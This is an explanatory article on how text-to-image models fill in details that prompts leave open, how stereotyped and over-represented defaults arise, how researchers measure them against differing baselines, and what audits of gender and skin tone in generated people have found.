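# Stereotypes and over-represented elements in text-to-image generation, and why pictures depart from what users ask for

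## What does a text-to-image model decide on the user's behalf?

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Examples include Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, OpenAI's GPT Image, Google's Nano Banana and Alibaba's Qwen-Image. A user types "a mover helping with relocation" and gets what looks like a photograph of somebody carrying boxes. The prompt doesn't specify the mover's sex, age, skin colour or clothing, or the street or weather. The picture has to show most of these, so the model supplies them.

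A text-to-image model fills in details that the prompt leaves open, and it tends to fill them in the same way each time. The content it tends to draw for such a detail is its default. Many defaults follow a stereotype, a widely held association between a social group and an attribute, such as the one between men and removal work. Others, such as how full a wine glass is or what colour a rose is, have nothing to do with social groups. Both kinds can lead to an over-represented element, meaning any visual content that appears more often than expected from a stated baseline. Some defaults also appear even when the prompt plainly asks for something else.

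### From prompt to picture

Most current text-to-image systems share one design. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on bias in these systems, divides it into a text encoder, a generative backbone and a decoder.

The text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that guide image generation. For years, text-to-image systems usually used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Newer systems often use a full language model instead. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), Qwen-Image encodes prompts with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles both text and images, partly because its representations of language and pictures are already aligned.

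The backbone then makes the image out of random noise. A number called the seed fixes that noise, so on an open model the same prompt, seed and settings give essentially the same picture, and a new seed gives a different one. In training, the network sees real images (in compressed form, $z_0$) mixed with noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

It learns to estimate the noise from the mixture $z_t$, the step $t$ and the embeddings $c$. Subtracting the estimate $\epsilon_\theta$ gives a guess at the clean image:

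$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sigma_t\, \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)}{\alpha_t}$$

Generation starts from pure noise. The network repeatedly moves part of the way toward this guess, then guesses again from the slightly cleaner result. Many recent models use a closely related procedure called flow matching. At the end, the decoder expands the compressed image into pixels. The user's words enter only through $c$. Everything else in the picture comes from the noise and from what the network has learned about which images go with such words. Most systems also strengthen the influence of $c$ with classifier-free guidance, which makes the images somewhat less varied.

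Text-to-image models settle the details a prompt leaves open at different stages of generation. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the finished image from the internal activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium partway through its 28 steps. Some questions concerned things the prompt left out, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt was just "capital letter a". On object placement, lighting and viewpoint, the answers at step 6 were already nearly as good as those at step 21. On texture, clothing, hair and colour, they improved considerably between those steps. This suggests that the composition of a scene is largely fixed while the picture is still a blur. Poor early answers are weaker evidence about timing than good ones, though, because the language model may have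 missed information that was already in the activations.

In many recent systems, a language model also rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it. The Microsoft Lens Team (2026) call this standard practice in *Lens*. In their system, a "reasoner" turns a vague request into a detailed prompt that resembles the captions in the training data, which average 109 words. A text encoder processes this prompt, then 20 denoising steps and a decoder produce the image. Any detail in the rewritten prompt is therefore already decided when the image model starts. The developer's system prompt guides the rewriting, and the user normally sees neither the system prompt nor the rewritten prompt.

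OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, gives an example of a revised prompt for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revision puts the scarf on the otter, which the original wording left unclear, and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style is "warm, heartwarming". *Rendering misrepresentation*, an account by the think tank Brookings of tests in March and April 2024, describes an older case in which the request "generate a banana" was rewritten as a description of a ripe, whole, unpeeled banana on a white background before DALL-E 3 drew anything.

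### Why every prompt leaves something open

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, point out that a description of reasonable length has to omit a great deal of visual information. Some details go unmentioned because they are normal, such as people wearing clothes. Others are implied, as "a monkey cutting a cake" implies something to cut with. Others depend on where the scene takes place, such as the currency, the licence plate and the side the steering wheel is on in "a man counting money in a car".

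A prompt is underspecified when it leaves open a detail the picture must show. Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from ambiguity in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*. "The man picked up the bat" is ambiguous because the bat could be an animal or a piece of sports equipment. "A breakfast plate" has one meaning, but people in different countries picture it very differently.

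Short prompts leave the most for the model to decide. *Draw and Tell* (2026) includes a test on the 100 shortest prompts in a standard collection, 52 of which are a single word. The model has to interpret an abstract word or a number before drawing it, and has to choose a setting, style and composition for a lone object. Longer prompts help, but Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, consider it nearly impossible to describe every detail of an envisioned picture in one prompt.

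An image model ordinarily returns a finished picture even when it has no basis for one, whereas a human illustrator could ask the client a question or leave a face blank in the first sketch. Simonen and colleagues give the example of "pagpag", a Tagalog word for a dish of scavenged leftovers, for which Midjourney might return a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face. Commercial services do sometimes refuse requests, but that hardly counts as leaving a detail open.

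A picture can leave some traits unclear, for example by showing a person from behind or putting an object in front of the face. *A Friendly Face* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023) checked how often this happened in portraits from DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Images in which at least one of the three annotators found no cue to gender made up no more than 6% of each system's portraits. For age, the figure was no more than 11%. The prompts contained the word "portrait", which invites a visible face, so other prompts may produce more ambiguous images. In nearly every case, though, the models had to "fill in the blanks", as Fraser and colleagues put it, with what they had learned from their training data.

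### Repeated defaults and overruled requests

Filling in blanks is unavoidable and often welcome. It goes wrong in two distinct ways.

A text-to-image model may fill in an open detail the same way nearly every time (a repeated default) or draw something other than what the user stated (an overruled request). A single occupation can show both. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-Image for "a mover helping with relocation" and got a man. They then asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation" and still got a man in every image they sampled.

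Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, make the same distinction in different terms. They use "attribute hallucination" for cases where "a doctor" consistently comes out as a man in a white coat, or "a wedding cake" as a tall, tiered, white one, and "attribute misalignment" for cases where the model misrenders a detail the user requested. The distinction is useful, but "hallucination" is an awkward word for a repeated default. Their definition covers any attribute the prompt does not imply, and every drawn cake has some colour, so even a single white cake would count, although it would take a long run of them, say two hundred in a row, to show a default.

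If a prompt says only "a glass of wine", the user hasn't specified how full the glass should be, so a model that always draws the wine well below the rim is applying a default. If the user asks for a glass filled to the brim and the model still draws it that way, it has overridden the request. Users complained about this in *Why Can’t ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. One reply blamed the training pictures, because restaurants hardly ever fill a wine glass to the top and so photographs hardly ever show a full one.

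That is more folklore than evidence, but researchers have documented similar failures. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), the paper on Google's early model Parti, lists a prompt for a plate with no bananas beside a glass without orange juice among its error cases. It warns that some visual features are so strongly correlated that it is hard to move the model away from them. In an example from *UReason* (2026), the prompt describes a plastic cup as "empty except for the ice", but the model draws brown liquid in it. The paper attributes this to the model's priors diluting the instruction, though the colour may have come from the reasoning text before the prompt, which had mentioned brown iced coffee.

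Newer and stronger models still have this problem. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) finds that current systems do substantially worse on prompts that explicitly request something contrary to fact than on ordinary factual prompts. The models that did best on the ordinary prompts, including Qwen-Image, did not always lead by as much on the contrary ones.

The two failures also call for different evidence. One picture of a man in answer to "a woman mover" is wrong by itself (allowing for the usual trouble of reading sex off a drawn figure). One picture of a man in answer to "a mover" is a perfectly good picture of a mover. It would be unsurprising from a model that drew men and women equally often, and just as unsurprising from one that never drew a woman. Even three men out of three would come up one time in eight from the evenly split model. Ten out of ten would come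 up about once in a thousand times, and by then the even split is hard to believe. A repeated default is a property of the whole set of images a model would produce for a prompt, so no single image can reveal it. (How often a model overrules requests is also a question about many images. That it has done so once is not.)

Checking images one at a time misses defaults that a model repeats across images. Dai and colleagues compared four models on prompts that did not mention the stereotyped attribute. GPT Image 2 matched the prompt most often, in 99.6% of its images, but it also had the highest average score for stereotypical content, 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5.

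### How long a user waits for the alternative

Suppose 95% of a model's images for some prompt show the default, and each image is an independent draw. A user who wanted the alternative but did not say so has a 5% chance with each image. Let $E$ be the average number of images up to and including the first one that shows the alternative. The user always generates one image, and with probability 0.95 is then back at the start:

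$$E = 1 + 0.95E, \qquad E = \frac{1}{0.05} = 20$$

If a model fills in an unstated detail the same way in 95% of images, a user who wants something else will need 20 images on average to get it, but the number varies widely. Half of such users would succeed within 14 images, while about 36% ($0.95^{20}$) would still have nothing suitable after 20. A user would need to generate 59 images for a 95% chance of success. If the user wants something other than the default for two unstated details, each with its own 95% default and independent of the other, the average rises to 400 images.

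Generating twenty images takes about a minute at the 3.15 seconds per image that the Microsoft Lens Team report, but looking and clicking through them is a lot of work for the user. OpenAI's interface for developers returns one image per request unless the developer asks for more.

Treating images as independent samples is reasonable when the prompt stays fixed and only the seed changes, but a prompt rewriter can break this assumption. If the language model adds "a man in work clothes" to the expanded prompt and the system then generates four images from that text, all four will probably show a man, so the user in effect gets one sample of the person's gender instead of four. Stating a detail is much faster than generating images until it appears, provided the model complies, which Qwen-Image did not do when asked for a woman mover.

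### What "user intent" can mean

Whether a picture departs from what the user asked for depends on how one interprets the user's intent. The narrowest interpretation includes only the words typed. Prompt following, which is whether the image shows what the prompt explicitly asks for, uses this interpretation, as do the automatic alignment scores that measure it.

Image models can also go wrong by taking words at face value. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) studies prompts that mention a thing without placing it in the scene, such as something a character is only thinking of or part of a figure of speech. Image models tend to draw it anyway. GPT-Image-1.5 could leave it out when the researchers added a sentence saying that it should not appear. Users do not normally write such sentences, and the paper argues that the model should infer which mentions belong in the picture.

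What a user asks for can also be read more broadly, as the picture they have in mind. Hahn and colleagues base their evaluation on this reading. A simulated user has a target image, gives a short description of it and answers questions, and the score depends on how close the generated image comes to the target. An image can fit the user's words without matching the picture they have in mind. In *Follow Up*, an informal test of Nano Banana 2, a user asked for a "full glass of wine" and got what a restaurant would call full, with space left at the top. That is a defensible reading of the words, but the user meant a glass filled to the brim and said so in the next prompt.

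However, users do not always have a complete picture in mind. Hahn and colleagues account for this by scoring each detail's importance, because someone who wants a picture of breakfast on a wooden table probably cares more about the food than the type of wood. Someone who types "a mover" may have no view on whether the mover is a woman.

In the broadest reading, what a user asks for is a picture that serves their purpose. Hutchinson and colleagues treat pictures as communicative acts, which have effects on the people who see them. For example, a removal firm may need images for a recruitment campaign that it hopes will encourage women to apply. Its manager types "a mover" with no particular face in mind. Every picture that comes back matches the words, and none contradicts a mental image, but a campaign showing twenty men and no women works against its purpose.

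An overruled request produces an image that contradicts the user's words, and so usually their mental picture and purpose as well. A repeated default fills in a detail the words don't specify, so it can conflict only with the mental picture or the purpose, and the system usually has no record of either. Sometimes it conflicts with neither. For example, the ordinary part-filled glass works well for a wine bar that wants a sign people can read from across the street.

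## How can one tell that an element is over-represented?

A repeated default can be seen only across a set of images, so measuring it starts with counting how often the element appears. Judging whether men appear too often among a model's engineers, or yellow among its trains, also requires an expected share for comparison. The usual sources for that share often disagree.

### Too often compared with what?

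Suppose a model draws 100 images for "an engineer" and 20 of them show a woman. With hypothetical figures for the workforce and the training data, the verdict on those 20 changes with the baseline:

| Baseline | Women expected in 100 images | Verdict on 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 30 too few |
| Workforce statistics | 15 | 5 too many |
| Training images | 30 | 10 too few |
| Women engineers' own account | no fixed number | depends on how the images portray them |

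The easiest baseline to apply gives every category an equal share, but the size of that share depends on how many categories are listed. Each of two sexes gets half, and each of the ten skin tones on the Monk scale gets a tenth, although probably no actual population has that mix of skin tones. Similarly, the expected share of yellow trains depends on how many colours are on the list.

Using real-world statistics avoids that problem, but someone has to choose the country and the year. Smith and colleagues cite an audit in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of US workforce figures. That result is informative about the models, but a user in Lagos may not care about the US workforce, and a firm recruiting women may want pictures that differ from its current workforce.

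Comparing a model's pictures with its training data shows only whether the model added a skew of its own (bias amplification) or reproduced one already in the data. Outsiders can't make this comparison without access to the training images.

A group's objections to how it is depicted are often not about how many of its members appear. If 18 of the 20 women in pictures of engineers wear spotless hard hats and smile at the camera while the men handle machinery, women engineers could reasonably object, whether there were 20 such pictures or 50. In the user studies that Smith and colleagues review, participants identified stereotypes of gender, race, age and disability, among others, and described them as disparaging or socially harmful. Most technical work doesn't address this kind of complaint. According to *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026), research on fairness in generative models has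 mostly looked at group proportions, with the aim of making them either equal or the same as in a target population.

Smith and colleagues also distinguish describing a bias from judging fairness. "Twenty of 100 engineers are women" and "30 fewer than an equal share" both describe a set of images. Calling the model unfair also requires an ideal that somebody is prepared to defend and a rule for how far from that ideal is too far. In their survey, they find that researchers largely don't defend targets such as 50/50, and that some researchers say they are measuring bias when they are actually comparing models with an ideal. For objects too, a count such as 97 part-filled wine glasses out of 100 describes the images, but whether 97 is too many depends on what people want the pictures for.

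### Turning a set of images into a number

The simplest measure is the default rate, the share of images from neutral prompts that show the stereotypical attribute. For the engineers it is 80%. *Language Agents for Detecting Implicit Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Models at Scale* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2023) instead measures the share of images showing whichever subgroup is in the majority. This avoids deciding in advance what the stereotype is, but it is biased upward. A model that draws men and women equally often usually won't produce exactly five of each in ten images, so the majority share averages about 62%.

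With more than two groups, one number per group becomes unwieldy, and researchers measure a distance between two distributions instead. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2019) defines the fairness discrepancy as

$$FD = \lVert p_{\text{ref}} - p_\theta \rVert_2$$

where $p_\theta$ lists the shares of the groups in the generated images and $p_{\text{ref}}$ lists their shares in a reference. For the engineers against equal shares:

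$$FD = \sqrt{(0.5-0.2)^2 + (0.5-0.8)^2} \approx 0.42$$

The distance is 0.14 from the hypothetical training data and 0.07 from the workforce. It has no sign, so five women too many and five too few give the same value. The definition allows any reference, but later papers often fix one. *Debiasing Diffusion Model* (2025), for example, uses the uniform distribution and treats a lower value as fairer.

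Both measures require somebody, or some program, to put every image into a group. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *T2IAT*, point out that this fails when an image shows no recognisable person, or several people. Their alternative adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which infers people's associations from how fast they sort words and pictures. To test whether a model links science with men and art with women, they generate images from a neutral prompt ("a person studying science"), then from versions with masculine and feminine words. An image encoder turns each picture into an embedding. The association of a neutral image $x$ is its average similarity to the masculine images $a$ minus its average similarity to the feminine images $b$:

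$$\text{Asc}(x) = \operatorname{mean}_a \cos(\vec{x}, \vec{a}) - \operatorname{mean}_b \cos(\vec{x}, \vec{b})$$

The test then compares the science images with the art images $y$, and divides the difference by the pooled standard deviation $s$ to get an effect size:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_x \text{Asc}(x) - \operatorname{mean}_y \text{Asc}(y)}{s}$$

If the science images average 0.05, the art images average 0.01 and $s$ is 0.08, then $d$ is 0.5, a medium effect by convention. To check whether chance could produce a gap this large, the test pools the two sets, splits them at random 1,000 times and counts how often the gap is larger.

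On Stable Diffusion 2.1, flowers were much more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects were ($d$ = 1.49), and careers were more strongly associated with men than family was ($d$ = 0.64). Science was not significantly more associated with men than art was ($d$ = 0.19), and Wang and colleagues conclude that the model lacks this bias. But in their own human check, student raters linked 75% of the science images to men and only 30% of the art images. The sets had only 20 images, but the gap is too wide to ignore. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the test measures similarity across the whole picture, including easels, telescopes and lighting, which may obscure the effect of the person's gender. A null result from this test is therefore weak evidence that a stereotype is absent.

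### Finding defaults that nobody listed in advance

To use any of these measures, one must first choose an attribute to check. Researchers readily think of gender and skin tone, but hardly anyone would think of the colour of trains. Several methods therefore use a language model to propose attributes.

*OpenBias* (2024) gives captions to a language model, which suggests possible biases, each with a question and a list of answers. The image model draws ten pictures per caption, and a model judge (a vision-language model that labels images) answers the questions. The severity score compares the entropy $H$ of the answers, a measure of how evenly they spread, with the maximum possible for $K$ answers:

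$$\text{severity} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K}$$

A score of 0 means an even spread and 1 means the same answer every time, so the baseline is again equal shares. The 80/20 split among engineers scores 0.28, which looks low for a four-to-one ratio. The defaults found with this method include yellow trains and laptops with an Apple logo.

*TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) starts from a single prompt, such as "a philosopher". GPT-3 lists ways the images might be skewed and writes altered prompts for each, such as one for a Native American philosopher. The image model draws 48 pictures per prompt, another model lists what they contain, and the method measures how much each altered set overlaps with the original. If the original pictures resemble one alternative much more than the others, the image model is skewed toward that alternative. Stable Diffusion 2.1 mostly drew Greek philosophers.

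MineTheGap, the method of Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025), in *MineTheGap*, goes further and searches for the prompts as well. It scores a prompt such as "a scientist" in five steps:

1. A language model writes 15 more specific versions, which should span what the prompt leaves open.
2. The image model draws 15 images from the original prompt.
3. CLIP embeds the texts and images, giving a table of similarities $S_{ij}$ between version $i$ and image $j$.
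4. The method finds the best-matching image for each version, and the best-matching version for each image. A version with a poor best match is a possibility that the images missed.
5. It takes the fourth-lowest value from each list of 15 best matches (written $Q$ below), averages the two and divides by the mean of the whole table.

$$\text{score} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(Q\{\max_j S_{ij}\} + Q\{\max_i S_{ij}\}\right)}{\operatorname{mean}(S)}$$

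Lower scores mean more bias, as a simple example with two images and two versions of the prompt, "a female scientist" and "a male scientist", shows. In this example, a matching pair has a similarity of 0.30, a mismatched pair has 0.22, and the lowest value is used in place of the fourth-lowest. If the model draws one woman and one man, every version and every image has a match at 0.30. The mean of the table is 0.26, so the score is 0.30/0.26, or 1.15. If the model draws two men, the best match for "a female scientist" drops to 0.22. The average of the two lowest values, 0.22 and 0.30, is then 0.26, and the score falls to 0.26/0.26, or 1.00.

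The search keeps the five lowest-scoring of 15 prompts, has the language model write two variations on each, adds five new random prompts, and repeats. It found a prompt for which FLUX.1 Schnell always put a dog on grass, and another for which Stable Diffusion 2.1 always zoomed in on violets.

To check their score, Cohen and colleagues used it to rank occupations and compared the ranking with US job statistics. The rank correlation was 0.72, against 0.64 for OpenBias. This advantage is uncertain because they tried three encoders, which gave 0.72, 0.63 and 0.62, and kept the best. The comparison also assumes that the image model's skews follow the American workforce, so a perfect measure of a model that departs from the workforce would score badly. Their user study supports the score better. It compared a mined prompt with a random one 40 times, and most participants found the mined prompt's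 images less biased in only four of those comparisons.

When a language model makes the proposals, its output becomes another baseline for what is plausible. If most of its 15 nurses are women, a set of images full of women will match them well. Chinchure and colleagues tested part of this problem by asking people which biases might matter for 100 prompts. People agreed with 90% of GPT-3's suggestions, but GPT-3 had suggested only 54% of the biases that people recognised. For social biases such as gender, the figure was 87%, so the gaps were mostly in the non-social defaults that an open-ended search is supposed to add. A newer language model may well do better. *AutoDebias* (2025), which presents a rival method to *OpenBias*, reports 31.1% accuracy for *OpenBias* and 91.6% for its own method. *OpenBias* had no result for details such as sleeve tattoos, which it was not built to find.

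### Why a stereotyped image can get a perfect alignment score

Developers more often report alignment scores, which measure prompt following. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) describes the main types. CLIPScore is the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and the image. Question-answering scores such as TIFA use a language model to split the prompt into small questions ("Is there a dog?", "Is it brown?"), which a second model answers from the image. GenEval runs an object detector on the image to check which objects are there, how many and where, and uses CLIP to check colours.

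An image passes GenEval only if it shows every element that the prompt specifies. With $P$ as the set of those elements, the score of an image $x$ is

$$\text{score}(x) = \prod_{k \in P} \mathbf{1}[x \text{ shows } k]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the element is there and 0 if not. A detail that the prompt leaves open has no factor in the product, so it can't change the result. For "a photo of three wine glasses", the detector counts glasses, and 100 images of the same three part-filled glasses of red wine all pass. A hundred male engineers would do equally well on a check for "an engineer". Averaging over many images doesn't help, because the average of 100 perfect scores is still perfect.

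CLIPScore compares the prompt with the whole picture, so it does not have quite the same limitation. But that could make matters worse, because if the encoder itself associates engineers with men, it will score a male engineer as a slightly better match for the word. The effect may be small, since the T2IAT study by Wang and colleagues found almost no gender association in CLIP's text embedding for "computer programmer".

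Alignment scores are now high enough that their failure to detect stereotypes matters. *RAISE* (2026), a method that repeatedly checks and refines its images, reaches 0.94 out of 1 on GenEval. In IMPLICIT-Bench, GPT Image 2 had the best alignment but also the most stereotyped images.

One remedy is to ask separately about things the prompt did not mention. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports alignment on a newer benchmark, GenEval2, and also runs a "habit probe", in which a model judge answers the same four yes/no questions about unrequested visual styles for every image. The probe can detect only the habits its questions cover.

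### How far to trust the measurements

Automatic labels describe only how a drawn figure looks, because the figure has no actual gender identity or ancestry. *GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026) uses a classifier to label faces as men or women, and estimates skin tone by matching the median colour of the skin pixels to the nearest shade on the Monk scale. Pixel colour also depends on lighting, so a model that draws prisoners in dim rooms could appear to give them darker skin. *GLEaN* applies these tools to composites, made by aligning many portraits for one prompt and taking the median of each pixel. Participants spotted biases in the composites as well as they did in a table, and faster. However, a composite shows what is typical and hides less common features, so the 80 male and 20 female engineers would probably merge into a man.

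Sexual orientation, many disabilities and most people's religion can't be reliably seen in a portrait, so a judge asked about them can only go by clothing and props, which are themselves stereotypes. Machines also label some visible traits much more consistently than others. The judge in *OpenBias* agreed with FairFace, a standard face classifier, on 93% of images for gender, 72% for age and only 56% for race.

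Small labelling errors can also shift the measured share. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, work out by how much. Let $p$ be the true share of women, $\alpha_w$ the chance that the classifier labels a woman correctly and $\alpha_m$ the same for a man. The share it reports is, on average,

$$\hat{p} = p\,\alpha_w + (1-p)(1-\alpha_m)$$

If 20% of the images show women and the classifier is 97% accurate for both women and men, the measured share of women is $0.2 \times 0.97 + 0.8 \times 0.03 = 0.218$, about 9% above the true share. A model that never drew a woman would appear to draw women in 3% of its images. Generating more images does not reduce this error, but if both accuracies are known, solving the equation for the true share, $p$, removes it. Using hand-labelled images from StyleGAN2, an older face generator, Teo and colleagues found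 that estimates from a classifier about 97% accurate were off by 4.98% of the true share, and that their correction cut the error to 0.62%. Several published debiasing methods had claimed improvements smaller than the uncorrected error.

Model judges also disagree with older tools and with one another. *EPIC* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 227 images that GenEval's detector had failed, and GPT-5.5 passed 190 of them. The paper attributes this to the benchmark's ageing detector, though GPT-5.5 may have been too lenient in some cases. *DynEval* (2026) shows examples where other evaluators make mistakes with negation and counting. Rankings of models change less from judge to judge than labels of single images do. When *UniGenBench++* (2025) rebuilt its benchmark with a different language model and also changed the judge, the new ranking correlated with the old at 0.92 and the top three stayed the same.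 This is reassuring about prompt following, but the judges could still share a bias, because a shared bias would leave the ranking unchanged.

Chinchure and colleagues estimated that their judge answered 18% of questions wrongly. In a simulation, these errors changed their final bias score by only 13%. But the simulation assumed that errors were spread randomly across images. A judge that regularly mistook short-haired women for men would skew the results toward men in every set of images.

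Even with perfect labels, a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. Teo and colleagues give an example of the usual practice: if a classifier labels eight of ten faces male, researchers treat the generator as biased at 0.8 towards men. But the exact 95% confidence interval for eight out of ten runs from about 44% to 97%, which includes an even split. For 80 out of 100 it is about 71% to 87%, so the invented set of engineers is compatible with a true share of women anywhere from 13% to 29%. The shortfall against equal shares is therefore clear, the shortfall against the training data (30%) is barely established, and the excess over the workforce (15%) could easily be due to chance. Searches such as MineTheGap score many prompts on 15 images each, so some of the lowest scores will also be due to chance, and identifying them requires new images from fresh seeds.

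Sampling error matters most when somebody wants to declare a model fair. Smith and colleagues distinguish target fairness, where a study names an ideal and measures the distance to it, from threshold fairness, where it also fixes how much deviation is acceptable. They find few studies that set such a threshold, and argue that any claim to have achieved fairness needs one that takes uncertainty into account. To show with 95% confidence that a model is within five percentage points of an even split, an auditor needs about 385 images for one prompt, even if exactly half of them show women. For 43 occupations, that comes to more than 16,000.

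## What do the models draw when the prompt leaves it open?

Most audits of defaults concern people. They usually generate many images from a neutral prompt, label the people who appear, and compare each group's share with a baseline. Fewer studies look at objects and places, and fewer still look at pictures that recur across unrelated prompts.

### People

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) generated 100 Stable Diffusion images for each of ten occupations and compared them with US labour statistics. By their labelling, 99% of the software developers in the images were white, compared with 56% of real ones. Every flight attendant was a woman, although women held only a slight majority of those jobs. The images also reversed a real difference between cooks and chefs. A larger share of cooks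 than of chefs identify as white, but most of the cooks in the images were non-white and most of the chefs were white. Bianchi and colleagues connect this with prestige, since chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks.

The exact percentages call for some caution because the labels came from CLIP, which Stable Diffusion also uses to process prompts. Bianchi and colleagues averaged the CLIP embeddings of real photographs for each group, then gave each generated image the label of the nearest average. If CLIP associates software with white people, that association could affect both the image and its label.

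In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 96,000 images from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2. White and masculine appearances were over-represented in all three models. The shares partly followed US labour demographics, but Luccioni and colleagues found that marginalised groups were consistently under-represented. The default gender could differ between models. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) found that the prompt "person" produced 70% men in DALL-E 2 and 66% women in Stable Diffusion. At least 70% of the people from each model were white. All these models date from 2022, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current service draws.

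*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) found the same split in a more extreme form in two much newer commercial systems. It tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (the first Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available on 28 January 2026. Each model drew 400 images for each of four prompts that most people would treat as interchangeable, all followed by the word "photorealistic". The face-analysis program DeepFace then labelled the 3,200 images.

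| Prompt | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Women, GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| a person | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| an individual | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| someone | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four prompts | 93.7% | 29.4% |

Pooling the two models gives 61.5% women, a mild skew that describes neither model. The wording strongly affected GPT Image 1.5, which drew almost only men for "a human being" and mostly women for "someone". Each figure is based on 400 images, so the sampling error is at most about five percentage points, and chance can't explain a swing of more than 70 points. A default rate therefore applies only to one model and one wording. An auditor who tested only "someone" would have concluded that both companies' models draw women by default.

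Both models drew mostly white faces. DeepFace labelled 96.4% of all the faces white. It found no Black or Asian faces among Gemini's 1,600 images, and 38 Black and six Asian faces among GPT's. If Gemini's true rate of Black faces were as high as 0.2%, 1,600 images would include none only about 4% of the time ($0.998^{1600} \approx 0.04$).

That calculation depends on the automatic labels being correct, and they are least reliable for race. Gemini's average skin tone ranged from 4.2 to 5.1 on the ten-point Monk scale, depending on the prompt, while GPT's stayed around 3.5. Some of the faces labelled white therefore probably had medium-brown skin. Balestri noticed that the women often wore visible blush, which darkens the measured skin tone and may explain part of the difference between the models.

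The average apparent age was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT. Both are close to the average age of the world's population, but the models drew hardly any children or pensioners.

#### Do newer models draw fewer men at work?

Comparing successive versions of one model family is the most direct way to see whether a default fades. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared four versions of Stable Diffusion, all of them now old. It covered 20 occupations, ten historically male and ten historically female, with five prompts per occupation and 20 seeds per prompt, for a total of 8,000 images across the four versions. DeepFace labelled the images, and the results were compared with US workforce data for 2023. The gaps in the table are in percentage points, and a negative gap means the images showed fewer women than the workforce data.

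| Version and release year | Men in all images | Average distance from 50% men | Gap to workforce, all 20 jobs | Gap to workforce, ten female jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (2022) | 77.0% | 28.9 | −27.1 | −41.1 |
| 2.1 (2022) | 77.3% | 31.5 | −27.6 | −39.8 |
| SDXL (2023) | 81.0% | 32.5 | −31.2 | −45.9 |
| 3 Medium (2024) | 70.1% | 29.1 | −20.4 | −26.0 |

Gupta and Brown summarise the shortfall of women as 20 to 46 points, but this figure combines two ranges. Over all 20 jobs, the average gap is 20 to 31 points. It reaches 46 only for the ten jobs that women mostly hold.

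Whether the newest version of Stable Diffusion is fairer than the oldest depends on the baseline. Measured against an even split of men and women, version 3 Medium is no better than version 1.5 (29.1 against 28.9). Measured against the US workforce, it is clearly better, largely because it draws more women in jobs that women mostly hold. But it draws fewer women as pilots, at 2%, compared with 12% to 20% in earlier versions and 9% in the US workforce. SDXL did worse than the versions before it on both baselines, so the skew did not shrink steadily.

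In many of these results, a general tendency to draw men seems to have outweighed the stereotype of the job. About 92% of US hair stylists are women, but SDXL drew 69% men. Version 2.1 drew 78% men for "social worker", where the real share of men is 18%. Bianchi and colleagues, by contrast, found that an early Stable Diffusion drew only women as nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants. The two studies used different prompts (only faces in one, mostly people at work in the other) and different labelling, either of which could contribute to the difference.

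There are also technical reasons to treat these results with caution. Gupta and Brown generated every image at 512 by 512 pixels, but SDXL's developers designed it for 1,024 by 1,024, so its poor results may partly reflect low image quality. They also ran DeepFace with a setting that returns a label even when the program finds no face. One of them checked 50 images by hand and agreed with 48 of the labels. Labeling errors are therefore unlikely to explain the overall male share of 76%, but they could be larger for a particular job.

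*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) used a different baseline, German employment statistics, and found instead that the five models it tested did not exaggerate the gender skew. The study generated 21,140 images covering 151 occupations with models from the same period: DALL-E 3, FLUX.1-dev, Midjourney v6.1, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. In technical and engineering jobs, every model except Playground drew a smaller share of men than the workforce contains.

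The two findings are less contradictory than they look. Gupta and Brown compared single occupations, whereas Klassert and colleagues compared broad sectors, in which too many women in one job can offset too few in another. Their prompts also included groups of workers and paraphrases such as "a person who manages finances for others", which produced less skew than job titles did. One set of German prompts used explicitly feminine titles, which would raise the share of women in any totals that include that set.

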